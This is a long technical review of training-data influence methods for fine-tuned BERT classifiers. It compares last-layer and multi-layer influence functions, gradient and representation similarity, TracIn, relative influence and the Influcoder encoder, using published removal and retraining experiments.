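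This is good evidence that the formula works for a linear classifier on fixed features, but weaker evidence that it works for a BERT fine-tuned as a whole. The film-review classifier was 82% accurate, compared with 90.6% for Pezeshkpour and colleagues' fine-tuned model, which suggests that Yang and colleagues did not fine-tune BERT on the task. If so, retraining could change only the classifier, as the formula assumes.

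### The cancellation argument

Yeh, Taly and colleagues argue in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (2022) that last-layer scores, including the representer points Yeh helped develop, are a poor choice for fully fine-tuned models. Nearly every training text uses the same last-layer weights, and different texts push those weights in opposite directions. If half the training examples push a weight up by 1 and half push it down by 1, the weight ends where it began. It accounts for none of what the model learned, but it still adds to the size of every example's score.

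They measure this for a set of weights by adding up the sizes of all the training gradients, multiplied by the learning rate, and dividing by how far the weights moved. In a small convolutional text classifier, the ratio was 1,863 for the first layer, 2,966 for the last and 16,789 for the biases. Leaving out just the 102 bias parameters improved the scores noticeably. Someone computing last-layer influence can also leave out the biases by not appending the 1 to the feature vectors.

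Their alternative uses gradients for the word embeddings, the table of vectors that BERT looks up at its input. A text has a nonzero gradient only for the words it contains, so the dot product of two texts' gradients is a sum over the words they share, including BERT's start and end markers. These gradients pass back through every layer, so they depend on context. For a shared "not", the dot product was 0.34 between two sentence pairs that used it for negation and had the same label, and −0.05 when one of the pairs used it in "not only".

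To compare methods, Yeh and colleagues removed the training examples that most supported a prediction, retrained ten times, and measured the average change in the correct label's probability. A more negative change is better.

| Model and task | Last-layer influence | Representer points | Last-layer gradients | Word-embedding gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small BERT, toxic comments | −0.008 | −0.008 | −0.013 | −0.100 |
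| Small BERT, news topics | −0.018 | −0.016 | −0.021 | −0.166 |
| BERT-base, MNLI | Not tested | Not tested | 0.006 | −0.198 |
| RoBERTa, toxic comments | −0.011 | −0.004 | 0.001 | −0.030 |

Yeh and colleagues summarise the advantage as 4 to 10 times. It is large in three of the four rows, but some rows are better evidence about BERT-base than others. The small BERT has only two layers and feature vectors of 128 numbers. For RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT, the standard deviations are around 0.02, as large as the gap between −0.011 and −0.030. The MNLI result is the most relevant and the most striking. Removing 60 examples chosen by a word-embedding method affected predictions more than removing 5,000 chosen by last-layer gradients, but the comparison did not include last-layer influence with the Hessian.

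Yeh and colleagues did include last-layer influence in another experiment, on 40 toxic-comment mistakes where the model was unsure. They removed the 50 training examples that most opposed the correct answer, then retrained the model. Retraining fixed 73% of the mistakes when the examples were selected with word-embedding gradients, 33% with last-layer influence, and 30% when nothing was removed. Removing the examples selected with last-layer influence therefore made little difference.

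Such tests are rare because they take so much computing. The MNLI comparison required 19,800 fine-tuning runs for 30 test examples. Each run took about 320 minutes of TPU time, for a total of more than 100,000 TPU-hours.

Word-embedding gradients take longer than last-layer influence but are still practical. Yeh and colleagues report times only for the convolutional classifier. With 50,000 training texts, scoring each test text took about 20 seconds with word-embedding gradients and 1 second with last-layer influence, after a few minutes of one-off work. On BERT, each word-embedding gradient requires a full backward pass. At the Hugging Face speed for a V100, the 6,920 gradients for SST-2 would take about 17 seconds, compared with 6 seconds for the feature vectors. Yeh and colleagues add up scores from three to five saved versions of the model, which would bring the one-off time to about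 a minute.

### Is cancellation the real cause?

The poor results for last-layer scores are more convincing than the explanation that training gradients cancel in that layer. The influence formula assumes that training has reached a minimum, where the training gradients cancel completely in every layer, so cancellation alone cannot make a layer useless.

Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, raise a related objection. Suppose a mislabelled example pushes a weight up by 1 and a clean one pushes it down by 1. The two gradients cancel, but a test example with a gradient of 1 gives them scores of opposite sign, so this weight separates them. Vitel and Chhabra prove that weights with high cancellation can better separate a noisy example from a clean one for some test example. The theorem doesn't establish how often this happens, so they also ran experiments.

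They added label noise to eight language tasks, scored the training examples with one group of layers at a time, removed the 30% with the lowest scores and retrained. The correlation between a layer's cancellation and the resulting accuracy ranged from −0.4 to 0.3, depending on the model and method. Yeh and colleagues predicted a negative correlation, and the strongest negative values came from word-embedding scores on RoBERTa-Large.

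The classification layer did badly in these tests too, seemingly because of how the scores were combined. A few very large scores can dominate an average over many validation examples. Vitel and Chhabra replaced the average with votes, in which each validation example gives the most votes to the training example it ranks lowest, slightly fewer to the next, and so on. With voting, gradient dot products from the classification layer rose from 10th to 2nd place on RoBERTa-Large and from 12th to 1st on Mistral 7B, a much larger language model.

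That fits the factorisation into error and similarity, as do the data from Yeh and colleagues. On toxic comments, the top 100 examples by last-layer gradients shared 49 with the top 100 by training error alone, but only 22 with the top 100 by feature similarity. The top supporting example for one comment was among the 20 strongest supporters or opponents for 39 of 40 test comments. Keeping the error terms but replacing the feature dot product with a simple measure of shared words improved the deletion result from −0.013 to −0.067. The same replacement did not help on MNLI, where a single "not" can reverse the label.

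Voting doesn't help explain a single prediction, because with one test example and one layer it leaves the ranking unchanged. But it makes using the last layer much easier to justify when many validation examples are used to clean a training set.

### How much the other layers add

In a translation model, influence estimates from the last few layers were much worse at finding mismatched sentence pairs than estimates from all layers. Schioppa and colleagues shuffled the translations of 256 out of 4,096 sentence pairs and tried to find those pairs by each pair's influence on its own loss. Average precision was 54% with Arnoldi iteration over all layers and 29% with only the last three decoder layers. The paper also cites Feldman and Zhang, who reported similar evidence from an image classifier and suggested that a network has already memorised difficult examples before the last layer.

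The opposite happened with Schioppa and colleagues' fine-tuned vision model, which is the closer match to a fine-tuned BERT. Using all of its parameters instead of the top 10% made the search for mislabelled images slightly worse. But the top 10% was about 30 million parameters, close to the number in the top four layers of BERT-base, so the result supports top-layer influence more directly than last-layer influence. Pezeshkpour and colleagues found that the two give similar rankings on BERT, which a later section examines.

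In recent work on larger models, the middle layers often work best. On Mistral 7B, Vitel and Chhabra found that the best layers gave accuracies 10–15% higher than the worst, which was usually the classification layer. *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (2026) tested every third layer of LLaMA-2-7B for choosing training data and found a peak around layer 15 of 32. For RoBERTa-Large, the model closest to BERT in these studies, the best results came instead from DataInf on the top six of its 24 layers, while plain gradient dot products worked best on the word embeddings. The best layer therefore seems to depend on the method as well as the model.

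Using layers spaced throughout the model avoids having to pick one region. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) computed EK-FAC influence on language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using only every second layer, every third layer, and so on. With every fifth or sixth layer, the correlation with the all-layer scores stayed above 0.9 in most settings, but fell to 0.6–0.7 on two of the four datasets. They also found that the attention matrices alone performed about as well as the other matrices and took much less memory.

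Vitel and Chhabra's results suggest why skipping layers works better than keeping only the last one. Training examples' scores were similar between neighbouring layers, but scores from early, middle and late layers agreed only weakly. In BERT-base, the attention matrices of every fourth layer have 7 million parameters, a fifth as many as the top five layers. Using only these matrices saves memory and shrinks the Hessian, but it saves much less computing time, because the backward pass still has to reach the lowest layer included.

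## Comparing gradients or representations instead of using the Hessian

Leaving out layers makes the Hessian smaller. The simplest methods don't use the Hessian at all. They compare the test example's loss gradient with each training example's, or compare the vectors that the model computes for the two examples.

In the table, g_t and g_z are the loss gradients of the test and training examples, x_t and x_z are their feature vectors, and η is the learning rate. Double bars mark the length of a vector. A high score means the training example supports the prediction, so the signs are the reverse of Koh and Liang's.

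| Score | Formula | What it leaves out of the influence formula |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | g_tᵀg_z | The Hessian |
| Gradient cosine | g_tᵀg_z / (‖g_t‖ ‖g_z‖) | The Hessian and the lengths of the gradients |
| TracIn | Sum of η g_tᵀg_z over saved copies of the model | The Hessian, but it adds earlier stages of training |
| Relative influence | g_tᵀH⁻¹g_z / √(g_zᵀH⁻¹g_z) | The size of the training example's effect on the whole model |
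| Representation dot product | x_tᵀx_z | The Hessian, the labels and the prediction errors |
| Representation cosine | x_tᵀx_z / (‖x_t‖ ‖x_z‖) | The same, and the lengths of the feature vectors |
| Euclidean similarity | −‖x_t − x_z‖² | The same as the representation dot product, with a penalty on long vectors |

### One more training step

A gradient descent step on training example z moves the parameters by −ηg_z. To a first approximation, this lowers the test loss by ηg_tᵀg_z. The gradient dot product therefore measures how much one more training step on z would reduce the loss on the test example.

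Schioppa and colleagues describe comparing gradients directly as setting the Hessian H to the identity matrix, which treats the curvature as equal in every direction. The score therefore ignores how the other training examples would limit a change to the model, and describes how the change starts rather than where it would end. Wei and colleagues derive the same score as an approximation to the effect of further training. In their experiments, it was sometimes very accurate for a small amount of further training, but became less accurate as training continued.

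Charpiat, Girard and colleagues (2021), in *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective*, proposed both the dot product and the cosine, but with gradients of the network's output instead of its loss. They were studying a network that learned to align maps with satellite images from badly aligned examples. Its median error was 3.5 pixels, compared with 18 in its training data. They attributed this to the network averaging out label noise over similar images, so they needed a measure of which images it treats as similar. They avoided loss gradients because, with noisy labels, the directions of these gradients at the end of training depend on the leftover noise. Later papers credit them with both scores but use loss gradients.

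### TracIn

The gradient dot product uses only the final model. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced TracIn, which adds up effects over the steps of training. In its ideal form, a training example's score is the total drop in the test loss over all the steps that used that example, so the scores of all training examples add up exactly to the drop in the test loss between the start and end of training.

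The ideal form assumes plain gradient descent on one training example per step. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls this unrealistic because training on single examples would be far too slow. The ideal form also requires the test example to be known before training starts. The practical version replaces the loss drops with gradient dot products and computes them only at a few checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). The dot products approximated the loss changes well on a small digit classifier, where predicted and actual changes at each step had a correlation of 0.978.

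With C checkpoints, TracIn takes C times as much computation as a gradient dot product. For a BERT classifier fine-tuned for three passes, using a checkpoint from each pass would triple the computation, and the three saved models would take up 1.3 gigabytes. Schioppa and colleagues point out that publicly released models usually come with only the final checkpoint.

The final checkpoint may be the least useful one. Gradients are tiny once the loss has levelled off, and Pruthi and colleagues warn that scores from the final model alone can be noisy. They recommend choosing checkpoints from periods when the loss is falling steadily. On the digit classifier, a single checkpoint from the middle of training matched the full TracIn scores better than the last one did. Weighting checkpoints equally instead of by learning rate made little difference on CIFAR-10 images.

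TracIn also treats duplicates differently from influence functions. If the training set contains two copies of a sentence, deleting one may change almost nothing, so leave-one-out retraining can give both a score near zero. Both copies can still get a high TracIn score, because both reduced the test loss during training.

### Why the same examples keep coming up

Training examples that the model fits badly have large gradients, so they can dominate the rankings produced by both the gradient dot product and TracIn. When Pruthi and colleagues used TracIn on a classifier of encyclopedia articles, they removed misclassified training examples from the results because the same ones had strong scores for many test articles.

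Dividing by the lengths of the gradients removes this effect. For a two-label linear layer without biases, the gradient is rx for one label's weights and −rx for the other's, where r is the prediction error for the first label. Its length is √2 |r| ‖x‖, so the gradient cosine is

2 r_t r_z x_tᵀx_z / (2 |r_t| |r_z| ‖x_t‖ ‖x_z‖) = ± cos(x_t, x_z)

The sign is positive if the two examples have the same label and negative if they don't. The sizes of the errors cancel. In the table below, the test example has an error of 0.1 and every feature vector has a length of 10.

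| Training example | Error | Feature cosine | Gradient dot product | Gradient cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same label, well fitted | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.95 |
| Same label, badly fitted | 0.9 | 0.2 | 3.6 | 0.2 |
| Other label, well fitted | 0.02 | 0.9 | −0.36 | −0.9 |

The gradient dot product ranks the badly fitted example first, although its features barely resemble the test example's. The gradient cosine ranks the well-fitted example with the same label first.

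Part of this result holds for all of BERT. With two labels, the loss gradient over any set of layers is the prediction error times the gradient of the difference between the two raw scores. Taking the cosine between two loss gradients cancels the size of the errors but keeps their signs, so it also removes most of what Charpiat and colleagues disliked about the loss.

With more labels, each example's error is a vector. Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) show in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* that the gradient cosine for a linear layer is then the cosine of the two error vectors times the cosine of the two feature vectors. The error cosine is never negative for examples with the same label. For two MNLI pairs with different labels, it is −0.5 if each pair's error is split evenly between the two wrong labels, but it can also be positive. For example, it is +0.5 if one pair is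 labelled "entailment", the other is labelled "neutral", and "contradiction" is the only wrong label to which the model gives any probability in both cases.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues ran a check on BERT that shows how much normalisation matters. They used each SST-2 training sentence as a test example and looked at whether a method ranked that same sentence first. Last-layer gradient dot products did so for 0.01% of the sentences, about one in the whole training set, while the gradient cosine did so for 95.9%. Some of the remaining 4% may be sentences that the classifier gets wrong, because a test gradient computed with the predicted label instead of the true one would point in exactly the opposite direction to the sentence's training gradient.

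Feature vectors can cause the same problem. In that check, the representation cosine and Euclidean similarity found every sentence, but the representation dot product found only 0.73%, presumably because a few long feature vectors had the largest dot product with almost everything. According to Hanawa and colleagues, with any dot-product score, an example with an extremely long vector scores higher than a better match as long as its cosine with the test example is slightly above zero. Such examples were rare in their image classifier, but the unnormalised gradient scores selected almost nothing else.

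Normalisation also has a drawback, because a gradient cosine no longer estimates how much the loss would change. A training sentence with an error of 0.0001 can score as high as one with an error of 0.5, even though removing it would hardly affect the model. Someone looking for mislabelled data may well want the badly fitted examples ranked first.

### Relative influence

Influence can also be normalised without dropping the Hessian. *RelatIF* (Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite, 2020) divides a training example's influence by the size of the example's effect on the model. This identifies the example that can change the test loss the most when reweighting may change the model only by a fixed amount. An outlier that shifts the whole model reaches that limit with a small change in weight.

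They measure this effect by the length of the parameter change, ‖H⁻¹g_z‖, or by the expected change in the model's losses. The second measure leads to the formula in the first table, a cosine in which the inverse Hessian weights the directions. For a two-label last layer, the size of the training error cancels in this formula too.

Barshan and colleagues found the most helpful training example for each of 10,000 test images. For a small CIFAR-10 network, ordinary influence functions returned only 2,279 different training images, and the model gave their labels an average probability of 0.43. Relative influence returned 8,336 different images, with an average probability of 0.93.

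For example, a network that classifies surnames by language correctly classified "Vasyukov" as Russian. For this name, last-layer influence returned Russian names that the network had misclassified as Japanese, such as "Jugai", while relative influence returned names such as "Gasyukov" and "Tzarakov".

The extra computation depends on how many layers the estimate covers. LiSSA can compute the numerator with one inverse-Hessian-vector product per test example, but the denominator requires a separate product for every training example. At about five minutes each, the 6,920 products for SST-2 would take up to 24 days. Barshan and colleagues avoid this by computing the denominators with a block-by-block approximation to the Hessian, similar to EK-FAC. If the estimate covers only BERT's last layer, the program already has the exact inverse Hessian, and computing all the denominators takes about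 as much arithmetic as running BERT on two sentences.

### Comparing representations

Removing both prediction errors from the last-layer gradient dot product leaves representation similarity. The labels enter the dot product through those errors, so representation similarity does not depend on the labels. In the table of three training examples, the one whose label differs from the test example's has a representation cosine of 0.9, nearly the highest, although a training step on it would raise the test loss.

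A user can take labels into account without more computation by listing the nearest same-label and other-label examples separately. With two labels and no biases, this comes close to ranking by the last-layer gradient cosine. The two methods still differ when features point in opposite directions. A training example with the other label and a feature cosine of −0.9 has a gradient cosine of +0.9, because training on either it or the test example would move the weights in nearly the same direction.

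For a fixed test example, ranking by Euclidean similarity is the same as ranking by 2x_tᵀx_z − ‖x_z‖². The dot product, cosine and Euclidean similarity therefore produce identical rankings if all feature vectors have the same length. Otherwise, the dot product favours long vectors and the Euclidean score penalises them.

Comparing representations also requires choosing which layer to take the vectors from. Charpiat and colleagues call this choice arbitrary and show that gradients avoid it. In a simple network, the dot product of two output gradients is a sum over all the internal values in all the layers. Each term multiplies the values for the two inputs and weights the product by how strongly those values affect the output. Gradient similarity is a form of representation similarity in which the network determines how much each value counts. The sum is less direct in BERT, because every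 word position uses the same weight matrices and the gradient adds up the positions before the comparison.

### Computing and storing the vectors

1. Run BERT with dropout off on every training example and save the feature vectors. For last-layer gradients, also save the prediction errors. For gradients of more layers, run a backward pass on each example.
2. Do the same for each test example.
3. Compare each test vector with every training vector.

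On SST-2, computing representations for the 8,741 training and test sentences takes one forward pass each, or about 7 seconds in total at the Hugging Face speed for a V100. Last-layer gradients take the same time. Gradients over the top five layers would take about 13 seconds at the speed of batched fine-tuning, or a few minutes at the slower speed that Guo and colleagues measured for separate gradients.

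Storage differs far more. The table assumes four bytes per number.

| Stored for each training example | SST-2 (6,920) | Full MNLI (392,702) |
|---|---|---|
| Feature vector | 21 megabytes | 1.2 gigabytes |
| Last-layer gradient | 43 megabytes | 3.6 gigabytes |
| Top-five-layer gradient | 1 terabyte | 56 terabytes |
| Top-five-layer gradient, projected to 4,096 numbers | 113 megabytes | 6.4 gigabytes |

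A program doesn't have to store the last-layer gradients, because it can compute their dot products from the features and prediction errors. For SST-2, the features take up 21 megabytes, and the errors, one per sentence, take up another 28 kilobytes.

Storing the full top-five-layer gradients makes little sense, because a drive that reads 2 gigabytes per second would need eight minutes to read a terabyte, longer than recomputing the gradients would take. Processing the test gradients in blocks is better, as with the LiSSA vectors earlier. With blocks of 50, the SST-2 test set would take 37 passes over the training data.

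Random projection reduces this to one pass. It also works better here than with influence functions, because there is no matrix to invert and preserving dot products is enough. *Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026) compared gradient cosine rankings before and after projection on a language model with 1.7 billion parameters. With 8,192 numbers per example, the two rankings had a rank correlation of 0.95 for individual queries. These were gradients of small LoRA matrices, so the result may not hold exactly for ordinary BERT layers.

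### When a query is nearly free

Once the vectors are stored, finding the most similar training examples is a nearest-neighbour search. A search index speeds this up by grouping similar vectors in advance, so that each query is compared with only some of them. The search is approximate because it can miss a close vector in a group it skipped. Pruthi and colleagues propose indexing TracIn in the same way, by joining each training example's gradients from all checkpoints into one long vector and shortening it with random projection if necessary.

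A BERT user rarely needs an index to find the most similar training examples. Comparing one test vector with all 6,920 SST-2 training vectors takes about 11 million operations, while running BERT on the test sentence takes about 4 billion. For the full MNLI training set, the comparison takes about a seventh as many operations as running BERT, and the two would be equal at about 2.6 million training examples.

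A similarity query takes almost no compute only when both the training vectors and the test vector already exist. Fine-tuning the model again changes the vectors, so the program must re-encode the whole training set.

An index can also support influence scores if it stores H⁻¹g_z for every training example. But as Schioppa and colleagues point out, this only moves the computation to building the index. Building it would require an inverse-Hessian-vector product for each training example instead of each test example.

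### Does similarity measure influence?

Representation similarity takes no account of training, which is the obvious objection to it. A sentence would get the same score if the model had never trained on it, or if its label were reversed. Gradient scores can also be computed for sentences outside the training set, but they have a clear meaning there that a feature cosine lacks. Pruthi and colleagues interpret TracIn in that case as the effect the example would have had if training had used it at each checkpoint.

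Pezeshkpour and colleagues concede the point, writing that "there is no guarantee that similarity reflects 'influence' at all". They reply that similarity may still find useful training examples, and that one can test whether its rankings agree with those of more complex methods. This is reasonable, but the case for similarity then depends entirely on such tests, which the next section covers. Hanawa and colleagues instead want to show users familiar cases that make a prediction understandable. For this, a similar example with the same label may be enough, even if removing it from the training data would not change the prediction.

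A small experiment by Barshan and colleagues suggests that the objection matters in practice. They retrained a linear digit classifier with one training image removed at a time and measured the change in the loss on a particular test image. The loss changed by an average of 0.0106 when they removed the most influential image, 0.0086 when they removed the top image by relative influence, and 0.0048 when they removed the nearest neighbour. The standard errors are about 0.0025, so the differences are uncertain. The nearest neighbours also appear to be based on pixels, and features from a fine-tuned BERT contain much more information about the task.

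### Training an encoder to imitate gradients

Influcoder tries to combine the speed of representation similarity with the rankings of gradient similarity. Kachler and colleagues designed it for large language models, for which even one gradient per training example takes a long time. They train a small encoder so that the cosine between its vectors for two texts predicts the cosine between the large model's gradients for them:

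1. Compute the large model's gradients for a sample of training texts and queries, covering only its LoRA matrices, and project them to a shorter length. The main experiment used 3,000 training texts and 1,500 queries.
2. Compute the gradient cosine for every pair of a training text and a query.
3. Train the encoder on these cosines. Half of the loss rewards a high correlation with the true cosines over a whole batch, and the other half puts more emphasis on the highest-ranked texts.
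4. Run the encoder once on each text to be scored, and compare the resulting vectors.

The smallest encoder has 68 million parameters and produces 512 numbers per text. For a target model with 4 billion parameters, it scored texts 35 times as fast as LoGRA did on that model, and 18 times as fast as LoGRA did on a smaller related model with 1.7 billion. Including setup, its total time fell below LoGRA's on the smaller model after 25,000 texts, and below that of LESS, a method based on gradient cosines, after 7,100.

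Kachler and colleagues also tested a 400-million-parameter encoder on two practical tasks, with a target model of 1 billion parameters. The tasks were to find 66 toxic examples among about 10,000 conversations and to find the training texts that state a given fact.

| Method | Toxicity: area under precision-recall curve | Time | Facts: recall in top 50 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder before this training | 0.544 | 126 seconds | 0.279 | 8 seconds |
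| Influcoder | 0.646 | 126 seconds, plus 247 for setup | 0.460 | 7 seconds, plus 462 for setup |
| Gradient similarity | 0.631 | 1,373 seconds | 0.493 | 889 seconds |
| LESS | 0.659 | 4,801 seconds | 0.499 | 2,607 seconds |

Learning from gradients clearly improved the encoder and closed most of its gap to the gradient methods. However, the encoder works only on texts like those it was trained on. In another experiment, its rank correlation with the true gradient scores was 0.60 on the kind of data used in training and 0.06 on ordinary web text. The encoder's training target also leaves out the Hessian, so at best it reproduces the gradient cosine, including any errors from ignoring curvature.

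The encoder would save little computation for a BERT classifier. Even the smallest one is more than half the size of BERT-base, so it mostly saves the backward pass. Setup in the main experiment used gradients for 4,500 texts, while SST-2 has only 6,920 training sentences, and computing all of their gradients with BERT takes minutes.

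## Whether the cheap methods find the training examples that matter

A fast method is useful only if the training examples it ranks highest affected the prediction. The most direct test is to remove those examples, fine-tune the model again and measure how much the prediction changes. Top-layer influence also needs checking, because BERT does not meet the assumptions behind the influence-function formula.

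### Removing the most influential tenth

Han and colleagues ran this test on top-layer influence. For each of 50 SST-2 and 30 HANS test examples, they ranked the 10,000 training examples, removed 1,000 of them and retrained. They repeated the experiment with five random seeds. The table shows the average change in the model's confidence in its prediction, in percentage points.

| Training examples removed | Sentiment (SST-2) | Inference (HANS) |
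|---|---|---|
| Most supportive 10% | −6.0 | −11.6 |
| Most opposing 10% | +0.2 | +2.0 |
| 10% with scores nearest zero | −1.3 | +1.0 |
| Random 10% | −1.7 | +0.1 |

The reported spread of these figures is 0.5 to 2.1 points, so removing the most supportive examples clearly had more effect than removing random ones. Removing the most opposing examples had a much smaller effect, and on the inference task it is hard to tell apart from the effect of random removal.

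Some of the fall in confidence may come from a change in label balance, because supportive examples tend to have the predicted label. If all 1,000 removed examples had it, a sentiment training set with equal numbers of each label would be left with 4,000 examples of the predicted label and 5,000 of the other. If the model's odds shifted by the same ratio, a confidence of 90% would fall by about 2 points. The same calculation for the inference task gives a fall of at most 4 points. Most of the effect would remain, but removing random examples with the predicted label would have been a better control.

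The test also provides little evidence about the Hessian, because the damping in Han and colleagues' program was so heavy that the scores were close to plain gradient dot products. Their result therefore supports top-layer gradient similarity nearly as well as it supports top-layer influence.

### Do the rankings agree?

Pezeshkpour and colleagues compared top-layer influence with cheaper methods. They drew 100 test and 500 training examples at random from each dataset, scored the training examples with every method, and computed the rank correlation between each pair of methods. A correlation of 1 means that two methods put the examples in the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. They found three patterns:

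- Influence over the top five layers and influence over the last layer gave similar rankings, and largely the same top examples.
- Leaving out the Hessian changed little. Influence ranked examples much as the gradient dot product did, and relative influence much as the gradient cosine did.
- Representation similarity correlated only modestly with the gradient methods.

The agreement between top-layer and last-layer influence is encouraging, but it may arise simply because, with two labels, both scores contain the training example's prediction error as a factor. If the errors vary a lot, both methods will put the badly fitted examples at the two ends of the ranking, even if they give different results for which examples resemble the test example. Comparing normalised scores across layers would show whether the agreement extends beyond the shared prediction error.

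LiSSA's settings could also explain why the Hessian made so little difference. Pezeshkpour and colleagues used a large scale parameter, and combining that with too few steps would make the influence score almost equivalent to a gradient dot product.

The modest correlation for representation similarity is less worrying than it looks, because the gradient and representation cosines for a two-label last layer rank same-label examples identically, apart from the effect of the biases. They differ only in where they place the other-label examples.

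A sample of 500 is also small for this purpose, because on average it contains fewer than one of the ten most influential examples in the SST-2 training set. A method's scores can also correlate highly with the full method's even if it misses the most influential examples. FastIF's scores correlated almost perfectly with the full method's, but its shortlists missed most of the top examples.

### Retraining without the top examples

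For the removal test, Pezeshkpour and colleagues chose 50 test examples from each dataset. For each, they removed the 50 or 500 training examples that a method ranked highest, retrained the model, and recorded the change in the probability of the originally predicted label. A larger drop in this probability suggests the method found more important training examples.

| Method | SST-2, 50 removed | SST-2, 500 removed | MNLI, 50 removed | MNLI, 500 removed |
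|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.028 | −0.021 | −0.039 | −0.029 |
| Euclidean similarity | −0.028 | −0.540 | −0.102 | −0.266 |
| Representation cosine | −0.072 | −0.430 | −0.088 | −0.306 |
| Representation dot product | −0.059 | −0.513 | −0.106 | −0.273 |
| Influence | −0.054 | −0.526 | −0.042 | −0.407 |
| Relative influence | −0.071 | −0.537 | −0.068 | −0.347 |
| Representer points | −0.114 | −0.490 | −0.002 | −0.230 |
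| Gradient dot product | −0.058 | −0.516 | −0.022 | −0.446 |
| Gradient cosine | −0.082 | −0.528 | −0.030 | −0.279 |

Every method does far better than random when 500 examples are removed. On SST-2 the methods perform similarly. Most are within 0.05 of each other, which is less than the standard error of about 0.07 for an average over 50 test examples, if each prediction either flips or stays the same.

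The methods differ more on MNLI, but their order depends on how many examples are removed. With 500 removed, the gradient dot product and influence have the largest effects, and the gap of 0.18 between the gradient dot product and Euclidean similarity is nearly two standard errors. With 50 removed, the three similarity methods have the largest effects, while influence and the gradient dot product do no better than random. The gradient-based methods may rank many badly fitted examples that have little to do with the test example above the useful ones.

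The drops on SST-2 are surprisingly large. Han and colleagues removed twice as many examples, and confidence fell by only 6 points, compared with about 50 here. Yeh and colleagues found almost no effect from deleting examples chosen by last-layer scores. The datasets, number of deletions and training settings differ, but Pezeshkpour and colleagues don't discuss the discrepancy. The large drops would make more sense if they had retrained only the classifier on top of fixed features. Yang and colleagues did this, and removing an average of 484 film reviews usually flipped the prediction. The comparison between methods is probably more reliable than the size of the drops.

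All the gradient methods in the table use only the last layer. Pezeshkpour and colleagues dropped the top-layer versions after the correlation test, so they never checked the five-minute estimate by retraining. The evidence for that estimate is indirect. It ranks examples much as last-layer influence does, and a similar estimate passed Han and colleagues' test. Neither group retrained BERT to compare top-layer influence with a faster method. For 50 SST-2 test examples, that comparison would take about four hours of scoring and 100 short fine-tuning runs.

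### Random models, shared words and near-copies

Three further tests by Pezeshkpour and colleagues require no retraining after examples are removed. The first compares a method's ranking on the trained model with its ranking on a randomly initialised one. If the two rankings are similar, the method probably reflects something other than what the model learned. On MNLI, every correlation was between −0.002 and 0.053. On SST-2, most were near zero, but those for influence, the gradient dot product and representer points were −0.30, −0.29 and −0.22. Pezeshkpour and colleagues take these three results as a sign that unnormalised gradient scores may be inferior. A method that assigned random numbers would also pass the test, so passing it proves little.

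HANS is a useful test because the training examples likely to cause the model's errors are known in advance. They are pairs whose two sentences share many words. Pezeshkpour and colleagues drew 1,000 HANS pairs and kept those the model wrongly labelled "entailment". For each of these, they measured the word overlap within the ten highest-ranked training pairs.

| Method | Average word overlap in the top ten |
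|---|---|
| Random | 0.40 |
| Sentence-BERT similarity, without fine-tuning on the task | 0.39 to 0.41 |
| Euclidean similarity | 0.57 |
| Representation cosine, relative influence, gradient cosine | 0.56 |
| Representation dot product, influence, gradient dot product | 0.44 |
| Representer points | 0.35 |

Normalisation matters much more here than the choice between gradients and representations. Fine-tuning also matters, since vectors from the fine-tuned classifier worked well, while Sentence-BERT, a model that produces general-purpose sentence vectors, did no better than chance. This makes sense because a classifier that relies on word overlap must represent it somehow.

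The measure ignores labels, though. It counts a high-overlap pair labelled "non-entailment" as a success, although such a pair trains the model not to use the shortcut. Representation similarity can't distinguish these pairs from the ones that encourage the shortcut.

The last test checks whether a method can find a near-copy. Pezeshkpour and colleagues changed each training text slightly, used the result as a test example, and looked at whether the original came first. After they replaced one token (a word or word fragment) with a random one, Euclidean similarity still found the original for 99.9% of SST-2 sentences and the gradient cosine for 95.9%. Influence found it for 0.01%. (Their text lists the gradient cosine among the methods that failed, but their tables show that it was the gradient dot product.)

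Deleting a token rather than replacing it lowered the success rate to about 66% on SST-2 and 37% on MNLI, even for the best methods. This is odd, because replacing a token loses the same information and also adds noise. Some detail of how the shortened texts were built may be responsible.

A near-copy also isn't necessarily an influential example. If dozens of other reviews make the same point, removing the copy may not change the prediction. The failure of influence functions here therefore doesn't show that their top results were wrong.

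### Further training and retraining from scratch

The removal tests restart from the pretrained model, so they measure what an example contributed to the whole training process. Wei and colleagues instead train the finished classifier a little more, with and without the example, to measure how sensitive it is to that example. Their method suits someone who downloaded a model and cannot repeat its original training.

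The two measurements can disagree. Suppose only one training review shows that "not bad" is praise. A classifier that has already learned this will probably still treat the phrase as praise after a little more training without the review, so the measured effect is small. Retraining from scratch without the review could produce a large effect, because the new model might never learn the phrase. If the loss is strictly convex, both procedures reach the same minimum when run to convergence, so the two measurements agree for regularised logistic regression on fixed features.

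On two regression tasks with tabular data, Wei and colleagues found that gradient-based scores had almost no correlation with the results of leave-one-out retraining from scratch, even though many of them matched the results of further training well. They didn't run the retraining comparison on BERT.

Their experiment on BERT used 50 random SST-2 training sentences and 100 test sentences:

1. For each training sentence, they trained the finished classifier for one more pass at a tenth of the original learning rate. They subtracted a small multiple of that sentence's loss from every batch, which cancels its weight over the whole pass.
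2. They repeated this with 100 random orderings of the data and averaged the resulting test losses.
3. They subtracted the average over all 50 left-out sentences, which removes the effect of simply training for longer.
4. They computed the cosine similarity between the results and each method's scores.

The gradient dot product and DataInf agreed best with further training, and EK-FAC came third. The first two results are largely the same, because DataInf's scores were nearly proportional to gradient dot products in most of the experiments. All the similarities on SST-2 were low, and Wei and colleagues say the methods may not resemble further training there at all. Averaging over more orderings brought the scores closer together, so noise in the further training explains part of the mismatch.

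The choice of training sentences limits what this experiment can show. A random sample of 50 from 67,000 will contain, on average, fewer than one of the 500 most influential sentences for a given prediction. All but one or two of the measured effects at either end were close to zero, so the cosine similarity depends mostly on whether a method gives large scores to those few sentences.

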